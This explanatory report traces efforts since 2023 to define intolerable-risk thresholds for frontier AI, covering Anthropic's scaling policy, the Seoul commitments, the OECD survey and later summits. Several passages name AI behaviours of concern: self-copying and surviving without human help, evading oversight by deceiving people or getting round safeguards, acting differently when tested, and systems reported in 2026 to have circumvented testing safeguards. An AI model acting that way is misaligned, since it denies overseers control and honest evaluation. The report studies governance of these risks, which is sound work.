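# Efforts to define intolerable-risk thresholds for frontier AI since 2023

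## Ways of stating how much risk is too much

Frontier AI models are general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced existing models. Since 2023, their developers, several governments and some research groups have tried to define how much risk from these models is too much to accept. They focus on severe risks, such as a biological weapons attack that kills thousands of people or the loss of human control over an AI system. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to define the point at which the severe risks of their models would be "intolerable". Attempts to define that point differ in what they measure, who sets the limit and what happens when a model reaches it.

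### Probability, severity and four kinds of threshold

Safety engineers treat risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) takes this definition from an international guide to safety standards and applies it to frontier AI. Multiplying the probability by the damage gives the expected harm. A one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an accident that kills 1,000 people has an expected harm of one death a year, and so does a minor hazard that kills one person every year. Many people would still regard the rare disaster as worse, since it could wipe out a whole town at once. Reflecting that preference requires more than a limit on expected harm, and one way to do it is to set a separate limit on probability for each level of severity.

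Limits on AI risk come in four kinds. One is a harm threshold, which is a kind or size of damage. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the AI company Anthropic (2023) used a harm threshold to define catastrophes as events on the scale of "thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage", with an AI model as the direct and necessary cause.

A capability threshold specifies something a model can do. Anthropic's policy contains one for autonomy, which a model reaches when it succeeds at 50% of a list of tasks that test for early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help. The 50% is a test score and doesn't indicate how likely a catastrophe is.

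A risk threshold is a ceiling on the likelihood of a harm of a given severity. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a rule that an AI system may not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing X amount of economic damage by more than Y percentage points, but it does not assign values to X and Y.

A compute threshold is an amount of computing power, usually the number of calculations used to train a model. It is at best a rough guide to danger, but a developer can know the figure before training starts, so it is useful as a trigger for closer inspection. Anthropic, for instance, promised to test for dangerous capabilities every time a model's "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better training methods) grew fourfold.

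Of these, only a risk threshold bears directly on whether a risk is acceptable. Anyone who uses a capability threshold instead has to translate capability into risk. To get from "this model can explain how to grow a pathogen" to "the chance of an epidemic rises by this much", an analyst must estimate how many people would try, how many would have failed without the model, how much it would help them and how large the outbreak would be. Several participants in discussions at the AI Action Summit named this translation as a separate difficulty, according to the OECD AI policy site's report *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, which has the same title as Koessler and colleagues' paper.

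### Severe, intolerable, residual, marginal

Calling a risk intolerable means judging that the chance of a severe outcome is too high to accept, so development or deployment must stop or change. A severe outcome can still be a tolerable risk if it is unlikely enough, which is why people board airliners even though a crash could kill everyone on board. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, describes safety frameworks in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) as a way to keep risk "within tolerable levels". These frameworks are the policies in which companies explain how they assess and limit severe risks. Keeping risk within tolerable levels requires somebody to have decided where those levels end. In the standard process that Ziosi and colleagues describe, an organisation makes that decision at the planning stage, before it analyses any particular risk, and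 later compares its findings with the limit it set. If it set the limit after seeing the estimate, it could choose one that the estimate already met.

Whoever sets a limit must also choose which measure of risk it applies to. Residual risk is what remains after a developer has applied its safeguards. Marginal risk is what a model adds to a chosen baseline, so the choice of baseline can determine whether the model exceeds the limit. In a hypothetical example, the yearly chance of some kind of attack is 1% when attackers have only books and search engines, and 1.5% once they have a new model. The model's marginal risk is half a percentage point. But if a competitor's model has already raised the chance to 1.5%, the new model's developer can claim that its model adds no risk, and every later developer can make the same claim.

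Anthropic foresaw this argument in 2023. It measured its models against search engines and textbooks, and explicitly left other companies' language models out of the baseline to avoid what it called a "race to the bottom". It allowed the baseline to move for other reasons. For example, a model could drop to a lower safety level if society's defences against biological or cyber attacks improved.

### A four-part test

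The most exact form a limit can take is a quantified acceptable-risk level. It has four parts:

1. a harm in countable units, such as deaths or dollars;
2. a maximum probability or frequency for that harm;
3. a period and a scope: per year or per model lifetime, and for one model, one company or all AI together;
4. a decision that follows if the risk exceeds the maximum.

A policy can lack one or more of these and still be useful, but if any of the four is missing, two people who agree on every fact about a model may still disagree about whether it is over the limit. The period and scope can change the answer by an order of magnitude. A 1% chance each year compounds to about 18% over twenty years (1 − 0.99²⁰). If ten companies each stay within a limit of 0.1% a year, and their risks are independent, the world could still face a risk of about 1% a year.

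Commercial aviation has a limit that passes the test. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies the designs of large passenger aircraft, issued a rule in *System Safety Assessments* (2024) that requires each catastrophic failure condition in an airplane's systems to be "extremely improbable" and not to result from a single failure. The rule defines an extremely improbable failure, without giving a number, as one that nobody anticipates during the total operational life of all airplanes of the type. The FAA's guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), equates the phrase with an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, or less.

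The rule and guidance together supply all four parts. The harm is two or more deaths, which is the FAA's reading of "multiple fatalities". The maximum frequency is 10⁻⁹, averaged over the operating life of every airplane of the type. The period is one flight hour, and the scope is one failure condition. The decision is whether to certify the design, and the FAA does not certify it if the manufacturer cannot show compliance. The maximum frequency is higher for less serious failures: 10⁻⁷ per flight hour where a small number of people might die or suffer serious injury, and 10⁻⁵ where the worst outcome is physical distress and possibly some injuries.

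The billion has a traceable origin. In the 1960s, while certifying Concorde, the British Civil Aviation Authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. It estimated that a tenth of these came from the design of aircraft systems, which gave a budget of one in ten million for all such causes. Checking every hazard against a collective budget proved impractical, so the authority assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

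10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

Two of those three inputs were rough assumptions. The FAA has kept the result because aircraft built under it and the related engineering rules have been acceptably safe in service.

The 10⁻⁹ limit applies to each failure condition separately, so the total risk can be much higher. If a type of airplane flies 90 million hours in total, a catastrophic failure exactly at the limit would be expected to occur 0.09 times over the life of the whole fleet, which fits the wording of the rule. With a hundred such failure conditions, the expected total would be nine. The FAA therefore warns that its figures are not accident-rate goals.

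The FAA also limits how much it relies on the number. Its guidance is voluntary, and manufacturers may propose another way to show compliance. A calculated probability below 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. For some emergency evacuation equipment, the FAA could not define scenarios that would yield a probability, so it requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead. It believes the probability of crew and maintenance errors cannot currently be quantified, and it excludes sabotage and other intentional acts from the external events that an analysis must cover. That exclusion considerably weakens the comparison with frontier AI, because much of the concern about AI is about deliberate misuse. Aviation shows that a regulator can write and enforce a limit with all four parts, but it is much less helpful for estimating what a terrorist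 will do.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical case with invented figures, a company tests a new model and finds that it can guide a person with modest training through making a dangerous pathogen. That ability is a capability threshold in the company's safety framework, which requires stronger safeguards before release. Analysts estimate a 2% chance per year that somebody will use the unprotected model in an attack that kills 1,000 people. The company adds filters, monitoring and checks on who may use the model, and the estimate falls to 0.1% a year.

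The safeguards have cut the risk by a factor of twenty, to 0.1% a year, and the expected harm from twenty deaths a year to one. The company has done everything its framework requires, but whether it should release the model is still an open question, because nobody in this example has stated a ceiling for the risk. The remaining risk is well below a ceiling of 1% a year for an attack of that size, but ten times higher than a ceiling of one in 10,000. Better testing would narrow the uncertainty around the 0.1% but would not show which ceiling is right.

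### The first policies and the Bletchley summit, 2023

The practice of publishing such frameworks began in 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, traces the concept to METR's own work in 2023 and dates the first pilot to September of that year. Anthropic's policy took effect on 19 September.

Anthropic sorted models into "AI safety levels", loosely based on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous organisms. It placed its then-current model, Claude 2, at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it passed the autonomy test, or if access to it would "substantially increase" the risk of catastrophic misuse. Before training a level-3 model, the company had to secure its systems against theft by non-state attackers. Before deploying one, it had to have world-class experts try and fail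 to extract dangerous help from the model.

The policy is most specific about what follows when a model reaches a limit. If a test triggered and the security measures for the next level were not ready, Anthropic would pause training. If a model had already exceeded the limit, staff would lock down access to its weights, the numerical parameters that make it up, and senior executives would meet to consider deleting them. To make exceeding a limit less likely, Anthropic set its tests to trigger early, with a buffer equal to a sixfold increase in effective compute. It reserved the right to loosen the restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards imminent global catastrophe. The company wrote these limits itself, and its board had to approve any changes.

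Of the four parts of the test, Anthropic supplied an approximate harm, a scope (its own models) and a detailed set of decisions, but no maximum probability. It used words such as "substantially" and "significantly" instead of a figure, and made deployment conditional on expert testing finding no risk of catastrophe. If a team spends dozens of hours on a topic and fails to get dangerous help, that is evidence that the risk is low, but how low remains a matter of judgement.

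Meanwhile, Britain was preparing to host the first international summit on AI safety. Its technology secretary asked the leading developers for their safety policies, which they published on 27 October, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. Anthropic's response, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, repeated the company's commitment to pause and urged all frontier developers to adopt similar policies.

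The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) suggested that companies set "risk thresholds" in advance, commit to particular safeguards at each one, reassess the residual risk once the safeguards were in place, and prepare to pause if the safeguards were missing. It said a good threshold would rest on observations specific enough that different observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met it. It also said that acceptance criteria "could be quantitative or qualitative", and gave the qualitative example, from established safety practice, of reducing risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". The paper proposed no figure and was presented as a potential menu for companies, with no force as policy.

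The British paper and Anthropic's policy both referred to thresholds, but the paper described risk thresholds, while most of those in the policy were capability thresholds. The first recommendation in *Responsible Scaling*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's comparison of the two documents, was that Anthropic and other companies should define verifiable risk thresholds.

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Its purpose was to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). On the opening day, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, which the UK government (2023) presented as a shared understanding of the opportunities and risks. The declaration contained no thresholds.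 Participants also agreed on who would host the next meetings, the first of which took place in Seoul in May 2024.

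## The companies' pledge at Seoul, May 2024

On 21 May 2024, the opening day of the Seoul summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. Nine are based in the United States, two each in South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, and one each in Canada, China and France.

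Each company promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, which France was to host in early 2025. The commitments are voluntary. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), in AGORA's archive of AI laws and policies, contains the full text. Its eight numbered paragraphs cover assessing risks, keeping them within limits and informing outsiders. Paragraphs II and IV deal with the limits.

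### The threshold and the promise to stop

Under paragraph II, companies "will" set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". They then assess whether a model has breached a threshold and monitor how close it is to doing so. They "should" also explain how they decided on the thresholds and give specific examples of situations in which their models would pose intolerable risk, which is weaker wording than the "will" used for setting thresholds. The examples could be the most useful part for an outsider, because a company would find it harder to reinterpret a concrete case later than a word like "significant".

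Under Paragraph IV, each company describes the process it will follow if a model's risk reaches the threshold, and continues to develop and deploy the model only if it assesses that the residual risk would stay below the threshold. "In the extreme", it commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if mitigations cannot keep the risk below the threshold. The promise covers development as well as release, which matters because someone could steal an unreleased model, or the company could lose control of it. There is no exception for a company whose competitors carry on, and no emergency exception like the one in Anthropic's 2023 policy.

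*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes this as a strong pre-commitment that puts preventing emergencies ahead of commercial pressure. That is a fair description of the sentence on its own, but in practice the commitment's strength depends on where the threshold is, and each company chooses the threshold at which it would have to stop.

Paragraphs II and IV also use the threshold inconsistently. In paragraph II, it is the point at which a risk would be intolerable without mitigation. In paragraph IV, the company compares it with the risk that remains after mitigation. That comparison works for a risk threshold. If the limit is a 1% chance of an attack each year, a company can start with a 2% chance and add safeguards that bring it below 1%.

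The pledge works less well for a capability threshold. Suppose the limit is the ability to guide a novice through making a pathogen. Filters may stop the public from using that ability, but the underlying model still has it, and a thief who obtained the weights might be able to remove the filters. Because the model is still over the threshold, the company needs a second standard to decide whether its safeguards are good enough. The only one in the text is the word "adequately", which is not defined.

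### What each company decides for itself

The pledge's closing definitions let companies base their thresholds on model capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place, the deployment context or other relevant factors. The only general requirement is that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached".

Suppose four companies each build the model from the earlier invented example, whose safeguards cut the yearly chance of a deadly attack from 2% to 0.1%. The four policies below are all consistent with the pledge, but they lead to different decisions about that model.

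| Company | Its threshold for intolerable risk | What it does with the model |
|---|---|---|
| A | The model can guide a novice through making a pathogen | Releases it if the company judges the safeguards adequate |
| B | A 1% chance of such an attack each year | Releases it with safeguards |
| C | A 0.01% chance of such an attack each year | Does not release it |
| D | Anonymous members of the public can use a model with this ability | Releases it to customers whose identity it has checked |

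The companies choose both the form of the limit and its level. B and C use the same measure, but their ceilings differ by a factor of 100. The companies also judge whether a model has crossed the limit. B's result depends on its own estimate of 0.1%, and an estimate ten times higher would put the model at the ceiling. In its October 2023 paper, the UK government wanted different observers to be able to agree. The Seoul definitions do not specify who should be able to assess a breach, so a threshold that only the developer can check would still qualify.

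Under the pledge, governments have a consultative role. Companies should define thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate". They should also consider the results of evaluations, including any by their home governments, and share with those governments some details that cannot be made public. Companies do not need government approval for their thresholds, and no government can overrule a company's finding that a model is below one.

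A company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters, which for most signatories is the United States. Britain helped to write the pledge but is home to none of the signatories, unless London-based Google DeepMind is counted separately from its American parent. Other countries could influence the thresholds through international agreements, because companies should align their thresholds with any relevant agreement that their home government has joined. In May 2024 there was little to align with, since the Bletchley Declaration contained no thresholds.

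Because the science is still developing, the companies' approaches to all eight paragraphs "may evolve", provided that the companies explain the changes and their reasons in public. There is a good argument for allowing this, since in 2024 nobody had much experience of testing models for dangerous capabilities, and a company that could never revise a threshold would have had a reason to set a very loose one. Revisions have been frequent. METR's *Published company policies*, for example, lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023 to version 3.4 in 2026.

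But a company can use the same clause to loosen a limit as the company approaches it. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the research group SaferAI found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. They point out that without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders cannot easily tell a weaker standard from a legitimate adaptation.

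The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks, graded nine developers in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). It reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Some have made a pause depend on what competitors do, a condition that does not appear in paragraph IV's promise to stop. A company that publishes its reasons for such a change could still argue that it is within the Seoul commitments, because the clause on evolving approaches also covers paragraph IV.

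### How far the pledge meets the four-part test

One part of a quantified acceptable-risk level is the decision about what to do when the risk is too high, and the Seoul text states that decision in full. The companies pledged not to develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep its risk below their thresholds. This consequence is clearer than those in most voluntary agreements.

The pledge does not set a level of harm, since it does not define "severe" or give a number of deaths or a sum of money. It also sets no maximum probability. Companies may use estimates of risk to define a threshold, but they may equally choose a measure that does not involve probability.

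The commitments set no time period for the thresholds and only partly define their scope. Companies apply their thresholds to "a model or system", so no one has to add up the risks across a developer's models or across companies. The commitments also cover only frontier models, so on a literal reading, a model that can help make a pathogen falls outside the pledge once newer models overtake it, even though it is just as dangerous.

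A company could fill all these gaps in its own framework. Stelling and colleagues examined the twelve frameworks that signatories had published and found that none stated the company's risk tolerance as a combination of probability and severity.

### Who joined and who published

Four more companies signed just before the deadline. On 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened, the UK government added Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI to the list (MLex, 2025). MiniMax and 01.AI are Chinese, and Zhipu had until then been the only signatory from China.

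METR keeps a public list of the frameworks. The table combines the March and December 2025 versions of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* with the dates the companies published their frameworks.

| Record | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Published a framework before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI |
| Published one between Seoul and the Paris deadline | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, xAI (a draft) |
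| Published one after the deadline | Nvidia |
| Published a different kind of document | IBM, Samsung |
| Had published nothing by December 2025 | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

Ten of the original sixteen therefore had some kind of framework by the deadline, including xAI, which did not release its final version until August 2025. IBM summarised its existing governance practices but did not provide a framework for severe risks, and Samsung published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices. Stelling and colleagues name six companies that have not kept the promise to publish, while *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* puts the number at eight, because they differ on whether IBM and Samsung kept it.

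Most of the companies that missed the deadline have still not published a safety framework. METR added no new company to its list of published frameworks between March and December 2025. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, to publish one. The institute did not review the other four companies in the last row of the table. One of them is Inflection AI, whose co-founder Reid Hoffman welcomed the pledge in 2024, saying the company looked forward to discussing its safety framework at the French summit.

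The promise to publish a framework contains no exemption for companies that fall behind, and these companies knew the definition of a frontier model when they signed. Some of them might still argue that they have nothing to assess because they have no frontier models. Inflection and the Technology Innovation Institute, for example, are not among the nine leading developers in the Future of Life Institute's index.

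Publishing a framework also does not complete the pledge. In a December 2025 comparison, METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, conditions for halting deployment in nine and conditions for halting development in eight. Only six contained all three: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Cohere's contained none. The absence of a capability threshold does not by itself breach paragraph II, because a company may use a different kind of threshold, but a framework with no conditions for halting is much harder to reconcile with paragraph IV.

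The companies did worst on explaining their choices. According to Stelling and colleagues, none of the twelve documented how it had set its risk tolerance, and almost all scored zero for seeking outside guidance on it. Paragraph II encourages both. Some companies may have consulted their governments privately, which SaferAI's scores would not reflect because they cover only the frameworks. If so, those companies left the consultation out of the document meant to show that they were keeping the pledge.

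### The case for a voluntary floor

The best evidence that the pledge had an effect is the number of frameworks that followed it. Three of the eventual signatories had one before the Seoul summit, and twelve had one by March 2025. The timing suggests that the deadline helped. Meta published its framework on 3 February 2025 and Microsoft on 8 February, according to the copy of METR's list in Longterm Wiki's *METR's Analysis of Frontier AI Safety Cases (FAISC)*, and the Paris summit began on 10 February. Some of these companies might have written a framework anyway, but it is unlikely that so many would have finished in the same week.

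Once the frameworks were public, people outside the companies could compare them, as METR and SaferAI did. Those comparisons would have been impossible if most companies had kept their policies private. When the UK government announced the pledge, Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, predicted that it would speed up the creation of shared standards and help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough.

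Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, makes a similar case for treating the pledge as a minimum, because voluntary commitments are flexible and companies in rival countries can agree to them even when their governments cannot agree on rules. Singer, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, does not think they replace regulation. He also considers the lack of Chinese signatories a substantial limitation, although the organisers had approached Chinese companies before the summit.

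In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed domestic safety commitments. Singer found them similar to the Seoul commitments, with some identical wording, on testing models for severe threats and being open about their limitations. The main difference, and the most important for intolerable risk, is that the Seoul commitments centre on setting red lines and planning what to do when a model crosses them, while the Chinese ones put more emphasis on securing data and infrastructure. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which are among the most important developers, have not signed the Seoul pledge, and in mid-2026 the Future of Life Institute found that neither had published a safety framework.

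Nobody enforces the pledge. The text provides for no penalties and no body to check compliance, and the six companies without a framework have faced no formal consequence for breaking their promise to publish one. Public scrutiny is the main substitute for enforcement, but the companies control much of the information it requires. They may withhold details if releasing them would increase risk, or would reveal commercially sensitive information out of proportion to the benefit. Paragraph VIII commits them to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing their risks and their adherence to the framework, so a company that involves no outsiders can comply by saying so.

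The same weakness affects the good practices that signatories endorsed alongside the thresholds, such as reporting publicly on their models' capabilities and limitations. Developers usually do this in a document called a model card. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without one, although its own framework also promised to share test results. Stelling and colleagues cite the case as a reason not to assume that companies will do what they have written.

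Several of the pledge's supporters saw it from the start as a step toward regulation. Yoshua Bengio, who led the international scientific report on AI safety, said that regulation would "obviously" have to accompany it. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said that it helped lay the foundation for domestic laws. The pledge has had some success in this respect, since California now requires large frontier developers to publish frameworks and can fine a company that violates its own.

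Yi Zeng, who directs the Center for Long-term AI in China, said that thresholds also needed to be "interoperable", so that each company's precautions would protect everyone. The pledge could not ensure this because it left its twenty signatories free to choose their own measures and levels. The day after the pledge, 27 countries and the European Union, but not China, said they aimed to develop shared risk thresholds before the French summit, as the law firm Freshfields reported in *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*.

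## The governments' plan for shared thresholds and the summits since

The governments set out their plan in the Seoul Ministerial Statement of 22 May 2024. The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) contains the full text. Ministers from 27 countries, including the United States, Britain, India, Kenya and Saudi Arabia, and a representative of the European Union signed the statement. Chinese officials attended the summit and joined that day's discussions on safety, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. China did not sign the statement, and the British release gives no reason.

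The ministers planned to work with companies, civil society and academics to identify thresholds at which the risk from frontier models "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations", and to define the capabilities that could create such risks. Their "ambition" was to develop proposals for consideration before the Paris summit, nine months later, so even complete success would have produced only a draft for discussion.

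### Severe without safeguards

The companies had promised the day before to define when a risk becomes intolerable. The ministers' thresholds mark an earlier point, where a model would pose severe risk without appropriate safeguards. A model above such a threshold needs safeguards, but the ministers did not specify how good those safeguards must be, or which risks would be unacceptable even with the best ones available.

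In the invented example from the first section, the yearly chance of a deadly attack is 2% without safeguards, which most governments would probably call severe, and 0.1% with them. The ministers' threshold applies to the model without safeguards, so the model stays above it whatever safeguards the company adds. Governments can use the threshold to tell that a company needs safeguards, but not whether it has enough.

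When the summit closed, Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, said companies would set thresholds "beyond which they won't release their models", and countries would "collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe". On her account, the companies would decide when to stop. The British press release called the governments' project "shared risk thresholds", but the ministers' statement does not commit them to expressing a threshold as a probability.

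Severity was still a reasonable place to start. Governments can agree that a capability is dangerous before they agree on how much danger to accept, and with a common list, developers in every country would know what to test for.

### The two capabilities

The ministers named two capabilities that could pose severe risks. One is the ability to "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. Non-state actors include terrorist groups, criminals and individuals, so a model that helps a government's weapons programme is not covered. The wording otherwise covers many kinds of help, including designing an agent, obtaining its ingredients and spreading it.

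The word "meaningfully" is difficult to apply because the ministers did not specify a baseline, meaning a type of user and a set of existing tools for comparison. Researchers need a baseline to measure uplift, the extra ability that a model gives a person. A model that explains standard laboratory methods helps a trained biologist very little but may save a novice months of work.

The governments tied this capability to existing law, including the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention and UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which obliges states to keep such weapons out of the hands of non-state actors. These instruments ban the weapons or their spread outright. They identify a harm to prevent, but they don't help governments decide how much risk of that harm to accept from a new technology.

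The other item is a "capability or propensity to evade human oversight". The ministers' examples were getting around safeguards, manipulating and deceiving people, and replicating and adapting without explicit human permission. This danger comes from the model's own behaviour and does not require a malicious user. A capability is what a model can do, and a propensity is how readily it does it without being told to. A developer can test the capability by asking a model to copy itself to another machine. Propensity is harder to measure because a model may behave differently when it detects a test. The ministers acknowledged that they needed more data on models that act with little supervision.

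The list does not include cyberattacks, although developers often set thresholds for them as well as for weapons and autonomy. Participants in a later discussion pointed this out, according to the OECD AI policy site's report.

The statement identifies kinds of harm but doesn't quantify an acceptable level of risk. It gives no number of deaths or sum of money, no maximum probability and no time period. The thresholds were to cover the design, development, deployment and use of frontier models, but the ministers recognised a role in managing risk only for models that are "commercially or publicly available", which excludes a model that a company keeps for its own staff. The statement specifies no decision to be made when a model crosses a threshold, and only implies that somebody should apply appropriate mitigations.

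### What the OECD's consultation found

The most visible follow-up came from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, which ran a public consultation from July to 1 October 2024. The OECD's *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems* listed the Seoul agreements first among its examples of growing interest in the subject. It said the 27 countries had "committed to setting risk thresholds", which is stronger than the ministers' own wording. The questions covered how useful compute thresholds are, what the alternatives are, how to set and measure a limit, and what to require of systems that exceed one.

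The OECD also ran an expert survey with outside researchers. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi et al., 2025) reports the results of both the consultation and the survey. The consultation drew 45 participants, and 166 of the 379 experts invited to the survey took part. The experts rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Statement about thresholds | Mean rating |
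|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify them | 1.56 |
| Governments should be able to enforce them | 1.46 |
| Countries should harmonise them | 1.14 |
| They should be numbers or numerical ranges | 0.62 |
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and others should set them | 1.08 |
| Governments and companies should set them together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone should set them | −0.42 |
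| Companies alone should set them | −1.43 |

The last statement received the lowest rating of all 98, though it nearly describes the arrangement at Seoul, where companies only had to consult others. Much of the objection seems to be about incentives. Respondents strongly agreed that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54) and that companies may play down risks to stay below them (1.44).

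Respondents were less supportive of making thresholds quantitative. Almost a third neither agreed nor disagreed, the largest neutral share for any statement. Respondents did want a risk threshold above which risks count as unacceptable (1.25), with different thresholds for different harms, such as deaths and economic damage (1.22). But they also thought that the lack of reliable methods for estimating risk would make such limits hard to set and apply (1.23). One participant in the consultation said that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability."

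Respondents strongly agreed that a company should scrutinise a system further before deploying it if the system exceeds a risk threshold (1.49). On average, they were neutral on a strict rule against deploying such a system (0.00), which Schuett and colleagues attribute mainly to the unreliability of current risk estimates. They favoured pausing development and deployment when a model crosses a red line (1.27), which the survey defined as a capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards. Support was lower for a pause when a model passes a capability threshold and its developer cannot put adequate safeguards in place (0.83).

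Respondents outside the private sector tended to agree that capability thresholds should derive from risk thresholds, so that reaching a given capability means the risk is probably unacceptable (0.70). This question matters for company frameworks, and private-sector respondents were close to neutral on it (−0.08).

The survey is weak evidence of what governments would agree to. About three-fifths of the respondents came from the United States, Britain and France. The questionnaire also had no question on whether thresholds were the right tool, and Schuett and colleagues accept that it may have implied they were. Their paper appeared in August 2025, six months after the summit for which the ministers had wanted proposals.

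### Paris and New Delhi

An earlier presentation of the survey was ready in time for the Paris summit. The OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI* sets out the agenda of a two-hour side event that the OECD and Britain's AI Safety Institute held on 7 February 2025, three days before the summit. The organisers cited the Seoul ministers' ambition as part of the background. Speakers came from AI companies, the European Union's AI Office and research groups, and included specialists in nuclear safety and aerospace engineering.

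Participants gave two reasons why aviation-style limits are hard to set for AI. Frontier systems are new and keep changing, so there are few past incidents to estimate a frequency from. They are also general-purpose, which makes their potential risks hard to estimate. Others objected that the nuclear industry was still new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. That is a fair answer to the point about novelty, and the aviation figure also began with rough assumptions. It is a weaker answer to the point about generality, because a reactor has one main purpose, while a language model may have millions of users who use it for different purposes.

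Participants also discussed the value judgement involved in deciding how safe is safe enough, and warned that a numerical threshold can hide it. The OECD site's report on the event lists what to do when a model crosses a threshold as an open question. It describes the discussions as having "started this urgent process", though the ministers had hoped to have proposals by then.

The Centre for Future Generations' *AI risk thresholds* had urged the summit to coordinate the work of the national AI safety institutes and the industry, with a shared research agenda and a trusted way to exchange information. The summit's final statement, published by the Prime Minister of Canada, contains no threshold and no such plan. Its signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments launched there. The only risks they promised to keep addressing were those to "information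 integrity". Fifty-eight countries signed, including China, along with the European Union and the African Union Commission. The Indian newspaper Business Standard reported that the United States and Britain refused to sign.

The two governments gave different reasons. The US vice president, JD Vance, told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. The British government complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Neither reason explains why the statement contains no thresholds, and the statement gives no explanation either.

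The next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, moved further from the Seoul plan. The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India in Belgrade, 2026) covers access to computing resources, economic growth, science, skills and energy efficiency. In the section on security, participants recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and appropriate policy frameworks. They promised to seek a shared understanding "while respecting national sovereignty". The word "risk" does not appear in the text. This time the United States, Britain and China all endorsed the declaration, together with 84 other countries, the European Union and a UN agricultural fund.

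The International AI Safety Report 2026, the scientific assessment that accompanies the summits, did not set shared thresholds either. Yoshua Bengio's team published it earlier that month, with a mandate to summarise evidence and not to recommend policies. The report counts twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and notes that the frameworks differ in the risks they cover, how they define capability thresholds and what they require when a model reaches one. It describes risk management as still mostly voluntary.

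The change in the summits' purpose is a more likely reason than measurement problems for the governments' silence about the plan. The Bletchley summit was about safety, while the hosts in Paris and New Delhi wanted to spread the benefits of AI and invited many countries that build no frontier models. Measurement problems may explain why the governments had no number to announce in Paris, but they could still have reported slow progress or set a new date. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress on global rules may become politically possible only in a crisis, when the harm from inaction is too great to ignore.

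### The return of the subject in late 2026

In September 2026 a group of Western leaders tried to revive international controls. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) warned that capable systems had recently circumvented testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities. Two years earlier, the Seoul ministers had listed circumventing safeguards among the possible sources of severe risk. Governments had never turned that list into thresholds, so they had no agreed way to judge whether these incidents crossed one.

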